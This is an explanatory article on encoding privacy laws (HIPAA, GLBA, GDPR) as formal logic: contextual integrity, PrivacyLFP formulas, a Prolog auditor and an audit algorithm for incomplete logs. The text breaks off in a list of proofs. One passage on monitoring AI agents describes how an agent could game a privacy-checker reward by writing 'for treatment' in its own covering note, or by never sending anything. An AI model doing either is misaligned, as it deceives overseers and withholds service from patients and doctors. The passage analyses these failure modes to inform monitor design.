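# Privacy law as machine-checkable rules, and its limits for overseeing AI agents

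## What it means to write a privacy law as rules a computer can check

To formalize a privacy law is to translate its text into a language with exact rules of evaluation, so that a program can compute whether a particular use or disclosure of personal data is lawful. Computer scientists began doing this in the 2000s, chiefly for two American laws, HIPAA (health records) and GLBA (financial records), and later for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They had in mind hospitals and banks, where managers want to know, for example, whether GLBA lets a bank give Bob's account details to Charlie. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) observed that the statute is too dense to serve as a day-to-day guide. Since 2025 researchers have also applied such rules to AI agents, programs in which a language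 model reads messages, calls software tools and sends data on somebody's behalf, and have proposed using the rules as a source of training signals for the models.

An agent may take thousands of actions a day, far more than a compliance officer can read, so a mechanical check is appealing. Its verdict follows logically from a rule and some facts, but a person or a model must first draft the rule and describe the event, and the logic can't establish whether they did so correctly. How far to trust the verdict therefore depends on that earlier work as well as on the logic.

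People wrote statutes as programs well before anyone tried this with privacy law. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which put much of a 1981 statute into Prolog, a programming language built on if-then rules. Under one rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. The program combined such rules and prompted the user for any missing facts. Nationality law is fairly well suited to this approach because birthplace, birth date and parentage are mostly matters of record. Privacy law is harder to write this way because it concerns streams of events and often people's reasons for acting.

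### Three laws and their defaults

The Privacy Rule is the federal regulation on health records that followed from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It binds "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and providers who transmit health information electronically. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Standards*, covered entities may not use or disclose protected health information unless the rule expressly permits it or, in two instances, requires it. The rule therefore forbids by default, and permissions make up much of its text. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024), a project to teach HIPAA to language models, used GPT-4 to sort 691 clauses of the regulations. GPT-4 labelled 269 of them as permitting some disclosure and only 40 as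 forbidding one.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) governs how financial institutions handle "nonpublic personal information" about their customers. Its central clause prohibits an institution from sharing this information with an unaffiliated company unless the consumer has first had the chance to object. A consumer who is notified and does nothing has therefore allowed the sharing.

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers every sector. It binds controllers, who set the purpose and means of data collection (Iezzi, 2021, *The Evolving Path of "the Right to Be Left Alone"*), and processors, who handle the data. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. It regulates "processing", which includes collecting, storing, combining and deleting data. Under Article 6, processing is lawful only on one of six grounds, including consent,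 so the GDPR too forbids processing by default.

These defaults determine how a program handles missing records. A program built on HIPAA raises a false alarm if a clerk forgets to record a patient's authorization, while one built on GLBA allows an unlawful disclosure if a clerk forgets to record a customer's objection.

### Contextual integrity and the 2006 logic

Most of the work on the American laws rests on contextual integrity, a philosophical theory of privacy. Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in a 2004 law review article as an alternative to defining privacy as secrecy or as control over one's data. Under this theory, privacy is a right to appropriate flows of personal information, and what counts as appropriate depends on the social context. For example, it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a drinking problem, but not for the doctor to pass the same information to the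 patient's employer.

A norm in this theory has five parameters, which *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists as subject, sender, recipient, data type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as with consent, in confidence, on notice or under a warrant. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, write a norm as a tuple of these five. In their example, a patient's (subject) medical record (type) may go from the primary care physician (sender) to a specialist (recipient) when the patient requests a referral (principle). To apply the theory by hand, one identifies the context, describes the flow, finds the norms that govern it and checks the flow against them. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, call this procedure the CI heuristic.

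Two years after the article, three computer scientists joined Nissenbaum to put part of the theory into logic. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) models agents who hold roles, know things about one another and send messages. Older policy languages had mostly specified who may open which file. The new norms also took account of whom the information is about and what the parties had done before or would do afterwards. To express these past and future actions, the model needs a trace (the time-ordered record of events) and temporal operators (logical symbols for phrases such as "at some past moment").

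Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a talk looking back on this work, matched a GLBA requirement to the five parameters. Financial institutions must notify consumers if they share their nonpublic personal information with unaffiliated companies, and the notice may come before or after the sharing. Sender, subject, type and recipient are all there, and the timing of the notice is the transmission principle. In the style of the 2006 logic the requirement becomes:

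```
inrole(p1, institution) ∧ inrole(p2, non-affiliate)
  ∧ inrole(q, consumer) ∧ (t ∈ nonpublic-personal-info)
→ (at some past moment)   send(p1, q, privacy-notice)
  ∨ (at some future moment) send(p1, q, privacy-notice)
```

Here `p1` sends `p2` a message containing information of type `t` about `q`; ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if … then". The literature calls a legal clause written as a formula like this a norm, in a narrower sense than Nissenbaum's. A positive norm permits a transmission if its condition holds, and a negative norm permits it only if its condition holds, as with the notice. A transmission complies with a whole law if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every applicable negative norm.

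Norms about the future make it hard to judge an action today. When the bank shares the file, nobody yet knows whether the notice will follow. Barth and colleagues therefore defined two kinds of compliance, which Datta, Blocki and colleagues restate in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*. An action complies weakly if it meets every requirement that bears on the present moment. It complies strongly if, in addition, the trace can continue in a way that satisfies all the later duties. Suppose a bank shares a file under a clause that requires it to notify the customer afterwards, but another rule bars it from contacting that customer at all. The sharing complies weakly but not strongly, because the bank cannot give the notice without breaking the other rule.

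For the logic they used, existing algorithms, called decision procedures, can answer such questions. However, *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) points out that the 2006 paper stated its norms in first-order temporal logic but could enforce them only in the propositional version. First-order logic has variables, so one formula can cover every patient and every message. Without variables, propositional logic treats "Ann's doctor sent Ann's record" as a single indivisible statement, unconnected to the same statement about Ben. This gap matters for hospitals, which have many patients, and closing it took several more years.

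The 2006 logic also leaves out contextual integrity's test of whether a norm is legitimate. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* calls privacy norms legitimate insofar as they support the ends and values of their context. The logic instead takes norms as given, in practice from the statute. The reason, according to Fan and colleagues, is that social expectations are subjective and hard to pin down, while legal texts are standardized. A program built this way can check whether a disclosure conforms to HIPAA, but not whether HIPAA permits the right disclosures.

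Benthall and Cummings raise an objection that bears more directly on AI. The five parameters assume that one piece of information about one subject passes intact from one party to another. If a company hands over a model trained on thousands of people's records, it is unclear who the subject is or which attribute has moved. The information type can be hard to specify even for a single person, since, as Chong and colleagues note, someone's film ratings can reveal their identity or sexual orientation. A formula that lists ratings as harmless will allow them to be shared despite that risk.

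### The logical vocabulary

The formalizations differ in notation but draw on a common stock of elements.

| Element | Meaning | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | A basic statement, true or false of given things | This message contains health information about Ann |
| Implication | If one thing holds, another must | If a message contains psychotherapy notes, the patient has authorized its release |
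| Exception | A condition that lifts a rule | … unless the therapist who wrote the notes is using them for treatment |
| "At some past moment" | Something happened earlier in the trace | The patient has consented to this disclosure |
| "Since" | Something has held from a past event until now | The customer has not objected since the bank offered the chance |
| "Within 30 days" | Something happens before a deadline | The hospital answers a patient's request for records within 30 days |
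| Obligation | An act that someone ought to perform | The controller must erase the data |
| Permission | An act that someone may perform | The doctor may send the test result |

A system can handle exceptions in two ways. DeYoung and colleagues write them into the formula, so the clause on psychotherapy notes can be satisfied by showing either the patient's authorization or that the notes' author is using them for treatment. Other systems keep the exception as a separate rule that overrides the general one. This stays closer to the layout of a statute, where the exception may be several sections away, but the program then needs an order of priority among its rules.

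"Since" nearly fits the GLBA opt-out. The obvious formula requires that the bank offered the customer the chance to object and that the customer has not objected since. But a bank could satisfy it by emailing the offer one second before handing over the file. DeYoung and colleagues noted that the offer cannot come immediately before the disclosure, because the consumer would have no time to respond. The clause sets no number of days, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one or leave the matter to a person. Such a difference between what the law requires and what its formalization requires is a specification gap. These gaps often occur where the law uses general words whose application is unsettled in some cases, a feature that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture.

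Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. The 2006 logic does not use it and treats a duty as a condition that a lawful trace satisfies. This works until someone breaks a rule and the law then requires something further of them. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must, with some exceptions, report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours, and must give reasons for the delay if it reports later. Written as a plain condition on traces, the 72-hour rule is false once the deadline has passed, and it leaves no place for the duty to give reasons. Rewriting the rule as "report in time, or report late with reasons" would make a late report count as full compliance, which is not what the article means. Deontic logics have ways to retain a broken duty while a secondary duty takes effect.

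### From an email to a verdict

Suppose that Dr Lee emails Ann's blood test to Dr Ortiz, a specialist. A program that is to judge the email cannot work on the email itself. Somebody or something must first turn it into predicates, a step known as fact extraction:

```
send(lee, ortiz, m, 10:04)
tagged(m, ann, blood-test)
attr_in(blood-test, phi)
inrole(ortiz, doctorOf(ann), 10:04)
purp(m, treatment)
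```

Lee sent Ortiz message `m` at 10:04, and it contained a blood test about Ann. Blood tests are a kind of protected health information (`phi`). Ortiz was Ann's doctor at that moment, and the purpose of the message was treatment.

Next comes the rule. Datta and colleagues use a simplified policy modelled on HIPAA, under which an entity may send someone's health information to another entity only if the recipient is that person's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the person has already consented. As a formula:

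```
send(sender, recipient, message, time) ∧ tagged(message, patient, type)
→ ¬attr_in(type, phi)
  ∨ (purp(message, treatment) ∧ inrole(recipient, doctorOf(patient), time))
  ∨ (at some earlier moment) consents(patient, sending(sender, recipient, type))
```

The program substitutes Lee, Ortiz, Ann and the blood test for the variables. The left side of the arrow holds, so at least one of the three alternatives on the right must hold too. The first fails because a blood test is health information (¬ means "not"). Both conditions of the second hold, so the program need not look for consent. It returns "permitted" and can report which alternative led to that result. Fan and colleagues work through almost the same case under the real regulation, where section 164.502(a)(1)(ii) permits a doctor to send blood test results to another doctor for treatment planning.

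The logic guarantees only the evaluation. Given those five facts and that formula, only one verdict is possible, and anyone who reruns the computation will get it. The facts themselves are less certain. A mail server can confirm `send`. Datta and colleagues assume that the sender tags each message with its contents, but Dr Lee typed a note and attached a PDF. The hospital's database may not list Ortiz as Ann's doctor before the first appointment. Datta and colleagues class `purp` as an uninterpreted predicate, one that the formalization names but does not define, and leave it to a human expert. If Ortiz actually wanted the result to recruit Ann for a drug trial, and the extraction step recorded "treatment", the program would correctly derive "permitted" from a false premise.

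Omissions can do more damage than errors, depending on which side of the rule they affect. Suppose the PDF has a second page with Ben's results and the extraction step misses it. No fact about Ben enters the program, so the left side of the rule is never true for him, and an implication with a false left side counts as satisfied. The disclosure passes without any sign that Ben's results went unchecked. If the missing fact is on the right side, such as Ortiz's role, and the program treats facts it cannot find as false, it flags a lawful email, which someone then reviews.

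A verdict of "permitted" means only that the encoded clauses permit the disclosure. Ann's blood test was sent electronically, so HIPAA's separate Security Rule also applies, according to the CDC's *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA)*. The formula above contains nothing about encryption or any other safeguard. Chong and colleagues make this point about all formal methods, which "can exclude only gaps that are expressible in those models".

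A language model can also do the whole task without formal logic. Fan and colleagues trained models to list the features of a case, cite the relevant clause and then write "Permit" or "Forbid". They tested four small open models on real American court cases. The highest score was 99.5 out of 100 for deciding whether HIPAA applied at all, but only 67 for deciding whether it permitted the disclosure (both figures are macro F1, which averages accuracy measures over the possible answers). Current models are far stronger, so these scores matter less than the difficulty of finding the cause of an error, which may be the model's reading of the facts, its choice of clause or its final inference. When a formal rule handles the inference, a reviewer only has to check the facts and the formula.

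### Blocking, auditing and training

For an AI agent, the trace consists of the messages it reads and sends, its tool calls, and any consents on file. A monitor, a program that checks the trace as it grows, can sit between the agent and its tools and stop an email before it leaves. Checking before the action is the only use that prevents the harm, but it also has the least information to work with. Datta and colleagues argue that, at the time of sending, there may be no way to determine the purpose of a disclosure, what the sender believes, or whether a required notice will follow. They suggest running their checking algorithm on a hypothetical log that already includes the planned action. The algorithm returns "no violation", "violation", or a list of the conditions still open, which the person about to act can check by hand. An agent working at speed has no such person to check them, so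 the designer must decide whether the monitor should block the action, allow it, or refer it to a human, who may take an hour to reply.

Auditing after the fact leaves more time for the check. By then the log includes later events, and a human auditor can supply the purposes and beliefs. But the recipient already has Ann's blood test. An audit can still detect the violation and establish who is responsible, so Datta and colleagues regard auditing as essential to enforcing privacy rules, alongside access controls.

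A privacy checker could also be used in reinforcement learning, to supply the reward that scores a model's outputs and so determines what the model learns to do. (Fan and colleagues instead trained their models to imitate worked answers, without a reward.) While a mistaken predicate in a monitor or an audit produces a wrong verdict about the case at hand, one in a reward shapes the model's behavior in every similar case. If the extraction step took a message's purpose from the agent's own covering note, for example, writing "for treatment" would raise the score whatever the agent was actually doing, and training would strengthen the habit.

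An agent can also satisfy formulas like those above more simply, by never sending anything, because they only set conditions that must hold if a message goes out. Dr Ortiz would then not receive the blood test. Benthall and Cummings point out that contextual integrity counts it as a privacy violation when patients cannot communicate with their doctors about their health. A reward based only on conditions for disclosure would still give the silent agent the maximum score.

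## HIPAA and GLBA in first-order logic

Barth and colleagues tried their 2006 logic on five clauses of HIPAA and four of GLBA, too few to show whether the method works for a whole statute, with its exceptions, deadlines and cross-references. In 2010 DeYoung and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University set out to encode every part of the two laws that determines when an organization may share personal information. The older logic could not express all of it, so they added purposes, clock time and rules that refer to themselves, and called the result PrivacyLFP.

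*Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), a 128-page companion report, presents the encoding clause by clause, with the legal text above each formula. It covers seven sections of the HIPAA Privacy Rule and two of GLBA. It omits other sections because they contain no rule about particular messages. For example, Section 6801 of GLBA requires agencies to set "appropriate standards" for the security of customer records, which cannot be tested with a formula about who sent what to whom.

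Chong and colleagues call this the first complete formalization of the disclosure-related clauses of both laws. That is true with some reservations. The model does not represent HIPAA's rules on what staff do with records inside a hospital, and it omits at least one rule about disclosure. Under §164.502(c), a hospital that has agreed to a patient's request to restrict the use of her records may not break that agreement. The companion report has no formula for this clause and defers to §164.522, which is not among the seven encoded sections. If a hospital had promised Ann not to send her test results to her insurer, the encoding would treat a message sending them to the insurer as if the hospital had made no such promise.

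### One formula for a whole law

The top-level formula is short:

```
at every time, for all p1, p2, m:
    send(p1, p2, m) → maysend(p1, p2, m)
```

The predicate `send` is true when `p1` is sending message `m` to `p2`, and `maysend` is true when the law allows it. The legal content is all in the definition of `maysend`:

```
maysend(p1, p2, m) = (P1 ∨ P2 ∨ P3 ∨ …) ∧ (N1 ∧ N2 ∧ N3 ∧ …)
```

The Ps are the law's positive norms, or permissions, and the Ns are its negative norms, or restrictions. They combine as in the 2006 logic, so a message that violates even one restriction is unlawful, however many permissions it satisfies. For example, if a therapist sends her session notes to another doctor for treatment, the message satisfies the norm permitting disclosures for treatment, but it is still unlawful unless the patient has authorized the disclosure.

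The full formula applies this test separately to each piece of information about each person in the message. An email with Ann's and Ben's blood results has to pass twice, possibly under different permissions. An exception to a restriction, like the one for psychotherapy notes, offers another way to satisfy the restriction, whereas an exception to a permission adds a condition. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital report domestic abuse but requires it to inform the victim.

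DeYoung and colleagues give these counts:

| Law | Positive norms | Negative norms | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 58 | 7 | 19 | 84 |
| GLBA | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The counts reflect the two laws' opposite defaults. HIPAA's permissions mostly name purposes, such as treatment, public health and law enforcement, and most of its few restrictions concern authorizations, opportunities to object, and patients' requests to see their own records. GLBA has no explicit permissions. No message could satisfy an empty first bracket, so the encoding includes a permission that is always true, and only the restrictions affect the result.

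HIPAA's default, as encoded, seems to forbid more than the law does. The Privacy Rule does not apply to de-identified records. The companion report argues that such records "escape" the formulas, because each norm applies only to protected health information. That works for the restrictions, which are automatically satisfied when they don't apply. But the top-level formula also requires at least one permission to apply, and for these records none does. Read literally, it would forbid a hospital to send out de-identified data, or a staff member's parking permit. Limiting the formula to protected health information would fix this. Because the formula is well formed, the problem can't be detected from the logic alone.

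### The treatment norm, symbol by symbol

Section 164.506(c)(2) lets a covered entity disclose protected health information for the treatment activities of a health care provider. In PrivacyLFP it becomes a positive norm with four conditions:

```
sender:        activerole(p1, covered-entity)
recipient:   ∧ activerole(p2, provider(q))
information: ∧ (t ∈T phi)
purpose:     ∧ (u ∈U treatment(p2))
```

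The first line requires the sender, `p1`, to be acting as a covered entity. PrivacyLFP distinguishes the roles a person holds from the role they are acting in, since a doctor may also sit on an oversight board. The second line requires the recipient, `p2`, to be acting as a health care provider to `q`, the person the information is about.

The symbol ∈T in the third line means "is a type of". Information types form a hierarchy, so a rule about protected health information (`phi`) also covers psychotherapy notes. Purposes form a separate hierarchy, written with ∈U. For example, giving a blood test counts as treatment. The term `treatment(p2)` means treatment by the recipient. The purpose `u` is a field of the message, so someone has to fill it in.

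Two of these requirements are not in the clause. The encoders added that the provider must be the patient's own, so that "providers cannot learn information about strangers", and that the provider must be the one who receives the message. Both additions are sensible, but they narrow the law. Suppose a maternity hospital sends a mother's test results to the pediatrician who is treating her newborn. The clause covers this, because the pediatrician is a provider engaged in treatment. The formula does not, because the pediatrician is not the mother's provider. A hospital that relied on this norm alone would withhold the results. The cause would be the encoders' interpretation, which they wrote down beside the formula, rather than a fault in the logic.

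### The right to object, and "since"

GLBA's opt-out clause, §6802(b)(1), is a negative norm. With the message predicates written out in words, it reads:

```
let x be the time now:
activerole(p1, institution) ∧ ¬activerole(p2, affiliate(p1))
  ∧ belongstorole(q, consumer(p1)) ∧ (t ∈T npi)
→ (q has sent p1 no objection to this disclosure)
  SINCE
  (a time y, with x ≥ y + c, when p1 notified q
   that it might make this disclosure)
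```

The left side limits the clause to cases where a financial institution sends an unaffiliated company nonpublic personal information (`npi`) about one of its consumers. The right side requires a notice at some past time `y` and no objection between then and now. PrivacyLFP has a "freeze" operator that stores the current time under a name, here `x` and `y`, so that a formula can compare clock times. The constant `c` is the time a customer must have to respond, and the encoding leaves its value open.

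The formula also has a gap that the companion report does not mention. Suppose Bob objects in January. In February the bank sends him the same notice again, and he throws it away. In April the bank shares his file. This satisfies the formula because the February notice is old enough and Bob has not objected since he received it. But he never withdrew his January objection, and nothing in the clause lets a new notice cancel an old objection. The encoders could close the gap by requiring that Bob have no standing objection, however old. They presumably never meant to let objections lapse. "Since" was the natural operator for the sentence they had in mind, and it gives the wrong answer only when there are two notices.

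### A clause that refers to itself

Section 6802(c) of GLBA deals with companies that receive customer information from a bank. Such a company may pass the information to another unaffiliated company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. To decide whether the company's message is lawful, one therefore has to ask the same question about an imaginary message from the bank. In the formula, `maysend` appears inside its own definition:

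```
(p1 received t about q from an institution p′,
 and p1, p2 and p′ are unaffiliated with one another)
→ maysend(p′, p2, t about q)
```

Usually the question stops there, because the bank got the information from Bob himself, but it can also be circular. Suppose Bob has accounts at two unaffiliated banks, A and B, which have sent each other his credit history, and A now wants to send it to company C. Because each bank received the history from the other, each may send it to C only if the other may. If nothing else in the law prevents it, it is consistent to conclude either that both banks may send the history to C or that neither may.

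A consistent answer to a circular definition like this is called a fixed point. The least fixed point makes as few messages lawful as possible, here neither bank's, and the greatest makes as many lawful as possible, here both. DeYoung and colleagues chose the greatest, arguing that a formalization should forbid only what the law rules out. This choice suits GLBA, which permits by default, but it is a view about how to read statutes and does not follow from the logic. The companion report recommends the least fixed point for any positive norms that refer to themselves, to avoid permitting more than the law does.

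The clause is also unclear about timing. The companion report, from April 2010, requires only that the bank could lawfully have sent the information at some time up to now. The conference paper, from October, requires that the bank could lawfully send it now. Suppose Bob objects after the bank has shared his file but before the recipient passes it on to someone else. The April formula still allows the recipient to pass it on, because the bank could once have lawfully sent it to that person itself, but the October formula does not. The authors say they don't know which reading is intended, and chose the second because the clause does not mention time.

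*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) identifies §6802(c) as the only transmission-related clause that requires fixed points in the logic. According to *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015), a simpler fragment of first-order logic can express all but one of the clauses that DeYoung's team formalized.

### A bank and three recipients

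Encoding §6802(c) also revealed what the researchers consider a loophole in the law. Suppose a bank gives Bob's account balance to a travel company, which passes it to an advertising agency, which passes it to a data broker. The four companies are unaffiliated, and only the bank is a financial institution. Bob has told the bank not to give his balance to the data broker, but has not objected to the other two receiving it.

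| Message | Condition under §6802 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank to travel company | The bank has notified Bob and he has not objected | Lawful |
| Travel company to advertising agency | The bank could lawfully send the balance to the agency directly | Lawful |
| Advertising agency to data broker | None, because the agency did not receive the balance from a financial institution | Lawful, despite Bob's objection |

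If the travel company had sent the balance straight to the data broker, it would have broken the law, because the bank could not legally have done so. The agency can send it freely, because section 6802(c) applies only to a company that "receives from a financial institution", and the agency received the balance from a travel company. The left side of the formula is therefore false, and the norm counts as satisfied. Since the rest of GLBA permits disclosure by default, the information loses all protection after two steps from the bank.

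DeYoung and colleagues propose that the clause should cover information that originated at a financial institution, even if it has since passed through several companies. Their definition is recursive. A company's information originated at a financial institution if the company received it from the institution, or from another company whose information originated there. They use a least fixed point here because the chain has to start at an actual financial institution. With a greatest fixed point, if two companies had only sent a file to each other, each copy could count as originating at a financial institution because the other did.

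They also think the loophole goes against the clause's purpose, which they take to be keeping information from anyone the bank could not have sent it to. That is their opinion of the statute's wording, and a regulator or a court might read the clause more broadly. Agencies also issue detailed regulations under GLBA, which the team chose not to encode. A careful lawyer could have found the gap without formal logic. But writing a formula requires specifying exactly who must have received what from whom, and the team noticed the gap while doing this.

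### What people still have to supply

DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas leave much undefined. The most important case is `contains(m, q, t)`, which is true if message `m` contains information of type `t` about person `q`. They consider the step from raw text to this classification too complex to define, and rely on people to do it. Every clause in both laws depends on this predicate except one, a GLBA exemption for certified public accountants. Virtually all HIPAA clauses and half of the GLBA clauses also involve somebody's purposes or beliefs. Seven eighths of the HIPAA clauses and two thirds of the GLBA clauses use other undefined predicates, especially ones for whether a message is of a particular kind, such as an annual privacy notice.

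A hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that a crime caused it. The formula for this rule requires that the sender is a covered entity, the recipient is a police officer, the patient is dead and the purpose is notification. It also includes the condition `believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime`. Without that condition, the rule would let hospitals send the police the records of anyone who had died. The program can check everything except this belief, which is likely to decide the case.

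In the companion report, an "oracle", meaning some person or system outside the logic, decides whether such predicates are true. Some clauses depend almost entirely on an oracle. HIPAA permits disclosures that are incidental to a lawful one if the hospital has met three other sets of requirements. The formula for this clause is a single undefined predicate, `incident-to-use-disclosure`, and leaves out those requirements. One GLBA exception requires compliance with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, and one predicate stands for the entire Act. These clauses count as encoded, but a computer can decide very little about them.

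HIPAA also does not make clear whether the purpose for which records are shared limits how the recipient may use them later. For example, a hospital may send records to a public health authority to help control a disease, but it is unclear whether the authority may then use them only for that purpose or for anything lawful. The stricter reading protects patients better, but it could also stop a laboratory from billing for a blood test because the doctor listed only "analysis" as the purpose.

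Even the parts that the encoders did define can go wrong. HIPAA does not, with some exceptions, let a hospital combine a patient's authorization with other documents. The companion report defines a predicate `violates-164.508b3` for authorizations that break this rule:

```
violates-164.508b3 = is-compound-authorization
    → (one of the permitted kinds of combination)
```

The right side describes an authorization that obeys the rule, so the definition appears to lack a "not". An ordinary standalone authorization is not compound, so the left side of the arrow is false, the implication is true, and the authorization counts as a violation. Another formula treats this violation as a defect that makes the authorization invalid. Taken literally, the encoding therefore rejects every ordinary authorization and can accept a forbidden combination. A test with one sample form would have revealed the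 mistake, but no program existed yet to run it.

### How much auditing would remain

Since so much depends on human judgement, DeYoung and colleagues suggest that when a doctor opens or sends a record, the system should treat any condition it cannot check as met, and auditors should examine those conditions later. Waiting for a person to confirm the purpose could delay care.

The team proposes two ways to reduce the auditors' work. One is to standardize documents. If a bank's lawyers approve a single annual notice and the bank sends that text to all its customers, nobody has to read each copy. The other is to design a job so that a condition always holds. For example, a hospital information desk that can see only directory information, and answers only directory requests, can't disclose other information or disclose anything for another purpose.

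With these measures, they estimate, the following numbers of clauses would need little or no work for each disclosure:

| Law | No audit effort | None, or a little by a trained non-expert | All encoded clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 17 | 47 | 84 |
| GLBA | 8 | 12 | 15 |

The other 37 HIPAA clauses and 3 GLBA clauses would need substantial work by medical or legal experts, for example to assess a doctor's professional judgement or compliance with another statute.

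The team estimated these figures by sorting the clauses by judgement, without timing any auditors or running the formulas on a hospital's records. The estimates also leave out the one-time work of approving templates and redesigning jobs. The paper refers readers to the companion report for the clause-by-clause classification, but the contents list of the April 2010 version doesn't list one, so the sorting is hard to check. The number of clauses is also a poor guide to workload. A hospital may send thousands of messages a week under the treatment norm and go a year without using the norm on suspicious deaths. If checking the purpose of a treatment message takes even a minute, that clause could occupy several auditors, although it is classed as needing only "a little" effort.

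### The Prolog version that could run

A group at Stanford had already taken a more practical approach. Vanderbilt hospital wanted to check whether messages sent through its patient web portal were legal under HIPAA, and *A prolog based HIPAA online compliance auditor* (Ho and Sundaram, 2008) describes an early version of a program to do this. The program represents each message by seven fields: recipient, sender, the person it is about, type, purpose, the request it answers, and who consented to it. It passes the message to one overarching rule, which calls the rules for each subsection until it reaches known facts.

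In the Stanford code that DeYoung and colleagues reprint beside their own formulas, the treatment clause has three conditions: the message is for treatment, contains protected health information, and goes to a health care provider. The recipient can be any provider, so this version would let the maternity hospital write to the newborn's pediatrician. Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram (2009) developed the approach further in *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System* and explored its use in a prototype hospital messaging portal. Their formalization covers three sections of the Privacy Rule, compared with seven in PrivacyLFP. On the project's web page, *HIPAA as Logic Program*, the Stanford researchers invite readers to check the translation against the regulation, statement by statement.

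Ho and Sundaram could test their program because it could be run. They wrote test cases for individual clauses and corrected several errors that these revealed. They also ran a script that tried every combination of values for the message fields, and found that the program allowed many messages they had not expected. They traced these to the clause that lets a covered entity disclose information for its own operations. That led them to a weakness similar to the one in GLBA. HIPAA regulates covered entities, and they found nothing in it to stop a contractor who overhears a diagnosis, or perhaps a retired doctor, from repeating it. They left it to lawyers to say whether other laws prohibit this.

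In the Prolog code that DeYoung and colleagues reproduce, the rule for §164.502 joins its ten subsections with semicolons, which mean "or". Beside two of them, including the duty to disclose no more than the minimum necessary, the programmers wrote the comment "must satisfy". They had evidently noticed that these are restrictions, but the "or" lets a message pass under another subsection without meeting them. PrivacyLFP's definition of `maysend` avoids this mistake by keeping permissions and restrictions in separate brackets. The Stanford method allows separate rules that forbid an action, but the reproduced code for this section has none.

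The Prolog version also could not handle duties about the future. If a patient arrives unconscious, a hospital may in some circumstances list her in its directory without asking, but it must give her the chance to object once that becomes practicable. PrivacyLFP expresses this with an "until" operator: either it never becomes practicable to ask her, or it remains impracticable until the hospital does so. The Prolog program checks each message using only facts already known. It can consider past events if someone attaches them to the message, as the consent field does, but it has no operators for what must happen later. DeYoung and colleagues give this as one reason the Stanford formalization covers less of HIPAA than theirs. However, Stanford had a working prototype, while PrivacyLFP had no implementation in April 2010.

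## Checking hospital records against HIPAA when facts are missing

In 2011, Deepak Garg, Limin Jia and Anupam Datta, who had all worked on the encoding, described a checking algorithm for PrivacyLFP in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. They designed it for incomplete logs, because a hospital's log rarely holds every fact needed to evaluate a formula. The list of who is whose doctor may be on another server, the deadline for a notice may not have passed, and no log records whether a doctor really suspected a crime. The algorithm, `reduce`, evaluates what it can from the log and returns a shorter formula, called the residual, which contains only the parts it could not decide. When more facts arrive, an auditor runs `reduce` again on the residual.

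### True, false and unknown

In `reduce`, every predicate about particular people and messages is true, false or unknown. The values of "objective" predicates, such as `send`, come from the log or a database. "Subjective", or uninterpreted, predicates stay unknown until a person supplies their values.

A rule can sometimes be decided even when a fact is missing. If a rule requires two conditions and one is false, the rule fails regardless of the other. If either of two conditions is enough and one is true, nobody needs to check the other.

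Suppose that Dr Lee's hospital has a house rule, stricter than HIPAA, with four conditions for sending out health information. The sender must act for a covered entity, the recipient must be a health care provider, the recipient must be the patient's own doctor unless the patient has consented, and the purpose must be treatment:

```
for every message m that p1 sends to p2, labelled with purpose u
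and tagged with health information of type t about q:
    inrole(p1, covered-entity)
  ∧ inrole(p2, provider)
  ∧ ( inrole(p2, doctorOf(q))
      ∨ (at some earlier moment) consents(q, sending(p1, p2, t)) )
  ∧ purp_in(u, treatment)
```

On day 2 Ann signs a form that lets Dr Lee send her blood test to Dr Ortiz. On day 7 Lee sends it, with the purpose label "second opinion". Ann has not yet had her first appointment with Ortiz. The algorithm searches the log for messages that fit the first two lines, finds this one, fills in the names and looks up each predicate:

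| Predicate | Evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lee acts for a covered entity | Roles database | True |
| Ortiz is a provider | Roles database | True |
| Ortiz is Ann's doctor | Roles database | False |
| Ann consented earlier | Form from day 2 | True |
| A second opinion is a kind of treatment | None | Unknown |

Putting these values into the formula gives the first line below, which simplifies to the second:

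```
true ∧ true ∧ (false ∨ true) ∧ purp_in(second-opinion, treatment)

purp_in(second-opinion, treatment)
```

The auditor now has one question to answer instead of five. The full output also includes a copy of the original rule that applies to every disclosure except this one, so the next run will check new messages without repeating earlier checks.

The auditor has only to decide whether second opinions count as treatment, because the program takes the purpose label from the sender. If Ortiz really wanted the result for a drug trial, an honest "yes" from the auditor would still clear the email. Datta and colleagues, in their survey of the same work, treat the purpose itself as unknown. That gives the auditor more to do, but it is the right approach because the auditor must then determine why the email was sent.

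If the log contained no consent form, the program could count consent as false only if the log were complete. If the hospital also kept paper forms, consent would be unknown and should appear in the residual as an open question. Somebody has to tell the program which records are complete, because it cannot work this out from the records.

### What the authors proved

Garg, Jia and Datta proved three properties of `reduce`:

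- **Termination:** every run finishes.
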